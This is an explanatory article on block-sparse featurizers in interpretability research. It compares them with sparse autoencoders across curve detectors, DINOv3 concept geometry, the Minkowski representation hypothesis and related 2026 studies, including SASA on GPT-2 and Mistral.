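When an SAE splits a curve across many features, researchers have to find those features and put them back together. Block-sparse featurizers are meant to avoid this by learning small groups of directions from the start, so that one group can represent a whole shape. Most tests so far use vision models, which contain a well-studied example of such a shape.

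### Curve detectors

In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues showed that a group of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to curved lines, each at its own preferred orientation. Together, their preferred orientations span 0° to 360°, but coarsely and with gaps. In 2024, Gorton trained SAEs on the same model and found features for many of the missing orientations.

The neurons and the features both tile the range of orientations, as SAE features tile temperatures in Llama. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the neurons and features are both fragments of one continuous shape. The Goodfire team designed block-sparse featurizers to recover such shapes whole.

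### Choosing blocks by length

Where a TopK SAE keeps the k largest numbers, a block-sparse featurizer computes a short list of numbers per block, treats the list as a vector, and keeps the k blocks with the longest vectors:

SAE: sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, kept if sᵢ is among the k largest

Block-sparse: zⱼ = Wⱼx + bⱼ, kept if the length ‖zⱼ‖ is among the k largest

The decoder then uses all the numbers in each surviving block, and training reduces the reconstruction error as in an SAE.

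Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 4.5, 0), where the first two numbers represent a compass heading and the last two a hue on a colour wheel. The heading block has length 5 and the hue block 4.5. With one active block, the featurizer keeps (3, 4), a heading of 53°, and drops the hue. An SAE with one feature per number and two active features keeps 4 and 4.5 instead. Its squared error is 9, compared with 20.25 for the block featurizer, but it changes the heading from 53° to 90°. An SAE can keep any combination of features, so it often reconstructs better with the same number of active values, even when it distorts a concept.

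Block-sparse featurizers also drop the rectifier. In the example, a heading of 233° is (−3, −4), and a rectifier would set both numbers to zero. With a rectifier, a block of two numbers could represent only a quarter of the circle, and a block of three only an eighth of a sphere.

Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change its length, which is all the selection rule depends on. The rotated axes still describe the same plane, whereas each rotation of an SAE's vectors on the compass circle gave a different dictionary with different labels. The individual numbers in a block therefore have no meaning of their own. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues use its length to see where a concept is present and apply PCA to its contributions to see how the concept varies.

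The decomposition method has three versions. The Vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version uses the same directions for both and keeps the directions within each block perpendicular to one another. The Group Lasso version penalizes the total length of the blocks' activations instead of fixing how many blocks are active.

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial 128-dimensional activations, each the sum of four factors from a set of 128. Half the factors were line segments, and half were curved shapes such as circles, tori and Swiss rolls. For each factor, they found the single block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence and measured how much of the factor's variance that block reconstructed. They allowed the SAE as many features per factor as the factor had dimensions.

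They also tested two other recent featurizers with multidimensional units. SMixAE uses groups of rectified features. MFA (mixture of factor analysers) treats each activation as coming from one of many regions, so it cannot represent several concepts at once.

| Featurizer | Share of variance recovered | After changes based on block sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Three block-sparse versions | 0.93–0.97 | – |
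| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Best possible, with the true subspaces known | 0.99 | – |

SMixAE already selected groups by length. The researchers removed its rectifier and had it select groups separately for each activation instead of across a whole batch. Because they made both changes together, the improvement doesn't show how much the rectifier mattered. For MFA, they kept its learned subspaces but added their contributions together. The whole test favours block-sparse featurizers, because the data follow exactly the model they assume. It shows that training can find the blocks when that model is true.

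### Counting bits on DINOv3

Nobody knows the true factors in a real network. Fel and colleagues trained their featurizers on DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. DINOv3 divides each image into 196 patches and computes a 768-dimensional activation for each. Larger blocks always gave better reconstructions, so reconstruction quality alone was not enough to choose a block size.

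They turned to description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

bits = which blocks are active + their numbers + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

If k of G blocks are active, the first term is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose k items from G. Choosing 8 of 4,096 three-direction blocks takes about 81 bits. For an SAE with the same directions and the same number of active values, choosing 24 of 12,288 features takes about 247 bits. The block code needs fewer bits because each chosen block activates three directions.

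To set the accuracy, the researchers rounded the activations more and more coarsely until DINOv3 became less useful. Performance on image classification and segmentation (outlining objects) hardly dropped until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the variance. Estimating depth needed about 90%.

At the 80% level, Grassmannian blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary size and number of active blocks. Two to four dimensions per block worked best. In these comparisons, the SAE had only as many directions as the featurizer had blocks, so specifying which were active took the same number of bits for both. The blocks saved bits by leaving less error, partly because they had more directions and more active values. The description length includes the bits for these extras, so the result still favours blocks, but the saving differs from the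 one in the example above. For the Vanilla version, the best size ranged from one to three dimensions, so a single direction was sometimes best. Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any exact block size.

Blocks also detected ImageNet's object classes better than single directions did. For each class, the researchers chose the best single block and used labels to find the best direction within it, which isn't possible with a one-dimensional feature. Maps of where blocks were active were also smoother than maps for single directions, by a factor of about five for blocks of four with 64 active units.

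### How many dimensions does a visual concept have?

To measure the dimension of individual concepts, Fel and colleagues gave each block up to 16 dimensions, more than it was likely to need, and calculated how many it used. Their main measure, the stable rank, divides the total variance of a block's vectors by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. A block that varies equally in only three directions has a stable rank of 3.

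The average stable rank levelled off near 3. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a less technical account of the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun add that blocks of 16 rarely exceeded 4. They suggest that visual concepts have few dimensions because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

The answer depends on the measure, though. The stable rank gives little weight to weak directions, while the effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread, gives them more. By effective rank, Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about 10 of their 16 dimensions, and Group Lasso blocks used fewer than 3. The finding that visual concepts have two to four dimensions therefore describes their strongest directions. Weaker directions can carry much of the difference between neighbouring values, as in the circle of weekdays.

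### One block for all orientations

The curve detectors are a good example. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1 and showed the model artificial curves at every orientation. One block was active at all of them, and its contributions formed a closed loop.

They split the loop into wave patterns like those for the weekdays. The first pattern repeats once per full turn, the second repeats every 180° and the third every 120°. Together these three contained 89% of the variance:

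| Repeats per turn | Share of variance in the block | Share with a plain circle and random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 0.04% |

The last column shows a control to check whether the higher patterns are artefacts, since any loop can be split into waves. The researchers kept only the plain circle in the block's input and replaced everything else with equally strong random noise. The higher patterns almost disappeared, so in the real data they come from the network.

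These patterns matter most for small differences in orientation. Over a small turn, each pattern adds to the squared distance in proportion to its variance times the square of its number of repeats. These contributions are 59, 73 and 108 for the three patterns, so the plain circle supplies only about a quarter of the total. The stable rank can also understate how many dimensions the loop occupies. Each pattern takes up two dimensions, so the loop occupies at least six. But if each pattern splits its variance evenly between its two dimensions, the strongest direction has 29% of the total variance, and the stable rank is only 3.4.

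The second pattern may explain the older observation that some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180°. Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons read from this shared loop, and that an SAE's many separate features for it are an artefact of the method. That is reasonable for SAE features, but neurons are parts of the network, and the next layer's weights connect to them individually, so the network itself also uses a tiled version of the loop. Fel and colleagues did not test how changing the loop would affect InceptionV1's output.

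### Arches, sunlight and pretzels

Some of DINOv3's blocks represent shapes nobody had looked for. Fel and colleagues describe one that responds to arches in both viaducts and churches. Position in this block changes smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. Another block represents position along a hand, from the wrist to the fingertips.

To check a block against a known quantity, the researchers rendered twelve 3D objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, and moved an artificial sun around them. They ranked all the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. For all twelve objects, the length of one block's vector tracked the amount of sunlight on the object, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. Fel and colleagues say an SAE would divide lighting among many features, but they did not test one in this experiment.

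These results show how images map to activations. To test causation, Fel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates images from text. They trained 16-dimensional blocks on one of its layers and found a block for pretzels. They prompted the model for a pretzel and kept that block fixed at a chosen point during four steps of image generation. Different points produced pretzels with different twists, braids and knots.

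Real inputs produce points that form a curved cloud inside the block. For a more systematic test, the researchers fitted a flexible two-dimensional grid to the clouds for hats, men and cups of coffee, and generated an image for each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, but the grid's axes had no clear meaning. For hats, the brim, crown and viewing angle changed together across the grid.

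These experiments show that position within a block affects the image, but the evidence is mostly visual. Fel and colleagues did not measure how natural the images were, or compare the results with those from steering along SAE features or straight lines. The prompt also already asked for a pretzel, so the block only had to determine which pretzel appeared.

### Sums of regions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gave a different picture of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The researchers trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features, which explained over 88% of the variance with only eight features active per patch. Some of the features used for classification were active everywhere except on the object. These features became inactive when the researchers removed the object from the image, so they did not simply represent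 background. A label based on the patches where such a feature is active would miss its dependence on the object.

Several findings did not fit a dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions. Many dictionary vectors were more similar to each other than random vectors would be, and some formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Within a single image, the patch activations varied smoothly between a few extreme points, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position. (Part of the similarity could come from the SAE, since an archetypal SAE builds its dictionary vectors from averages of real activations.)

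Fel, Wang and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis as an alternative. It describes an activation as a sum of weighted averages, one for each active concept:

activation = (average of archetypes from group 1) + (average of archetypes from group 2) + …

The archetypes are fixed points, and the weights in each average are zero or more and add up to 1. A patch showing a rabbit might combine an average that is mostly "rabbit" from a group of animals with one that is mostly "left" from a group of positions. The possible averages of one group fill a convex region, a shape without dents or holes. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum.

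| | Direction | Block | Convex region |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an active concept adds | A strength times one fixed vector | Any point in a small subspace | A weighted average of archetypes |
| Limit on its size | None | None | The edge of the region |
| Steering | Push further along the vector | Move within the subspace | Move towards an archetype, then stop |

If the hypothesis is right, steering has a natural maximum at the archetype. Pushing an activation further takes it outside the region, which could explain why the effect of steering with SAE features often levels off or reverses at high strengths.

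Part of the argument comes from the design of transformers. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the layer adds these outputs together, so the result is a point in a Minkowski sum. But this is true of any attention layer, whatever it has learned, and the residual stream also contains the outputs of neurons and earlier layers.

The direct evidence is preliminary. Straight lines between activations left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed inside it. However, a smooth curved manifold would give the same result. About ten archetypes per image matched or beat the SAE's reconstruction, but the test fitted new archetypes to every image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all of them. The test also used only one region per image, so it didn't check whether activations are sums of several.

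Even perfect data might not reveal the regions. A regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, and also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. Someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether the network had three concepts with two archetypes each or two concepts with three. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest using the outputs of individual attention heads to resolve it. Block-sparse featurizers avoid some of the ambiguity by assuming that each concept stays in its own small subspace and that few concepts are active at once.

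### When one concept takes two blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, independently tested the Grassmannian version on a similar set of artificial shapes. They also compared it with SAEs whose features they grouped after training by when those features were active.

| Method | Variance recovered, independent concepts | Variance recovered, correlated concepts |
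|---|---|---|
| SAE features, ungrouped | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features, grouped by the better of two methods | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks did best, especially when some concepts tended to occur together, which can mislead methods that group features by their activity. But 0.77 is well below the 0.93 or more in the original study, which reported each featurizer at its best setting. Jerpelea and Ananthram used 256 three-dimensional blocks, with as many active blocks as active concepts.

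The score was lower partly because some shapes still split, nearly always between two blocks. The shapes that split varied across ten training runs, and every shape fit into one block in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks didn't reduce the splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse. With twice as many active blocks as concepts, every shape split.

These pairs of blocks divided the dimensions of a shape between them, whereas SAE features usually divide a curve into stretches. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs through training. In each pair, both blocks began to specialise in the same shape early on, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular. By then each rebuilt something that the other missed, so there was no training pressure to remove either. The researchers say they do not fully understand why this happens.

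When two overlapping blocks would both be active on an input, their remedy, Tournament Top-K, keeps only the longer one active. If the overlap becomes large enough, the block kept more often represents the concept permanently. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on the correlated data. They did not report testing it on a real network. In DINOv3 and in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, most concepts were split across several ordinary blocks, so they had to remove those blocks together to see a concept's effect.

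Researchers also have to choose the block size in advance. Blocks that are too large can merge concepts, and Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three one-dimensional concepts share a block. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but larger blocks tend to have longer vectors and were selected too often. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size favored small blocks too much. Two other selection rules also failed. A good mixed arrangement had a lower loss, but training did not find it.

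### Guiding concepts into blocks

Labels can help gather a concept into one block. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used photographs in which people had outlined objects from 75 categories, such as birds and doughnuts. The outlines helped them choose starting directions for some blocks. During training, they also rewarded selected blocks for responding to the right patches and for rebuilding the difference between an object's activations and those of its surroundings.

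They compared this method with the Vanilla version on DINOv3, using 4,096 blocks of 12 dimensions.

| | Vanilla | Outlines used only for starting directions | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the object–surroundings difference rebuilt by one block | 21.4% | 23.6% | 42.8% |
| Accuracy in ranking object patches above others | 51.7% | 68.6% | 74.8% |
| Variance explained by the whole featurizer | 80.4% | 79.6% | 76.9% |

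One Vanilla block captured only about a fifth of the difference, even though twelve dimensions were ample for each concept. Guidance doubled that share but made the overall reconstruction worse. Neither share is likely to reach 100%, because a bird differs from the sky behind it in colour, texture and many other ways besides category.

Guidance also helped, though by less, with categories whose labels the researchers had withheld. In a smaller featurizer with 75 blocks, the best block for such a category detected it in 66% of the image crops that contained it, compared with 57% for Vanilla, at a false-positive rate of about 5% for both. But guidance needs outlines, so it loses part of the translation route's main advantage, which is finding concepts that nobody has labelled.

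### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language and video less well than images. In a companion article, they make a similar point about robot models, whose activations follow a path through time. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has since applied featurizers with multidimensional units to such models.

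*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) tested SASA, a method closely related to block-sparse featurizers, on the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. SASA also selects whole groups of directions, but a penalty lets each group shrink to the number of dimensions it needs.

They also prove how costly it is for an SAE to do without groups. If a concept varies freely in d dimensions and the SAE may use only k < d features for it at a time, the number of features needed for an error of ε grows at least in proportion to

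(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

With one active feature, halving the error takes at least about twice as many features for a two-dimensional concept, four times as many for a three-dimensional one and sixteen times as many for a five-dimensional one. With d active features, d directions are enough to reconstruct a d-dimensional concept perfectly, provided that strengths can be negative.

In Mistral, Dalili and Mahdavi compared the units that responded to the names of months. The SAE had 77 such features, and the 12 main ones accounted for 28% of their activity. SASA had eight such groups, and the two main ones accounted for 67%. Within the strongest group, the average positions of the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order. SASA also showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs in both models. In GPT-2, where the researchers gave both methods the same budget, SASA's reconstructions were less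 accurate.
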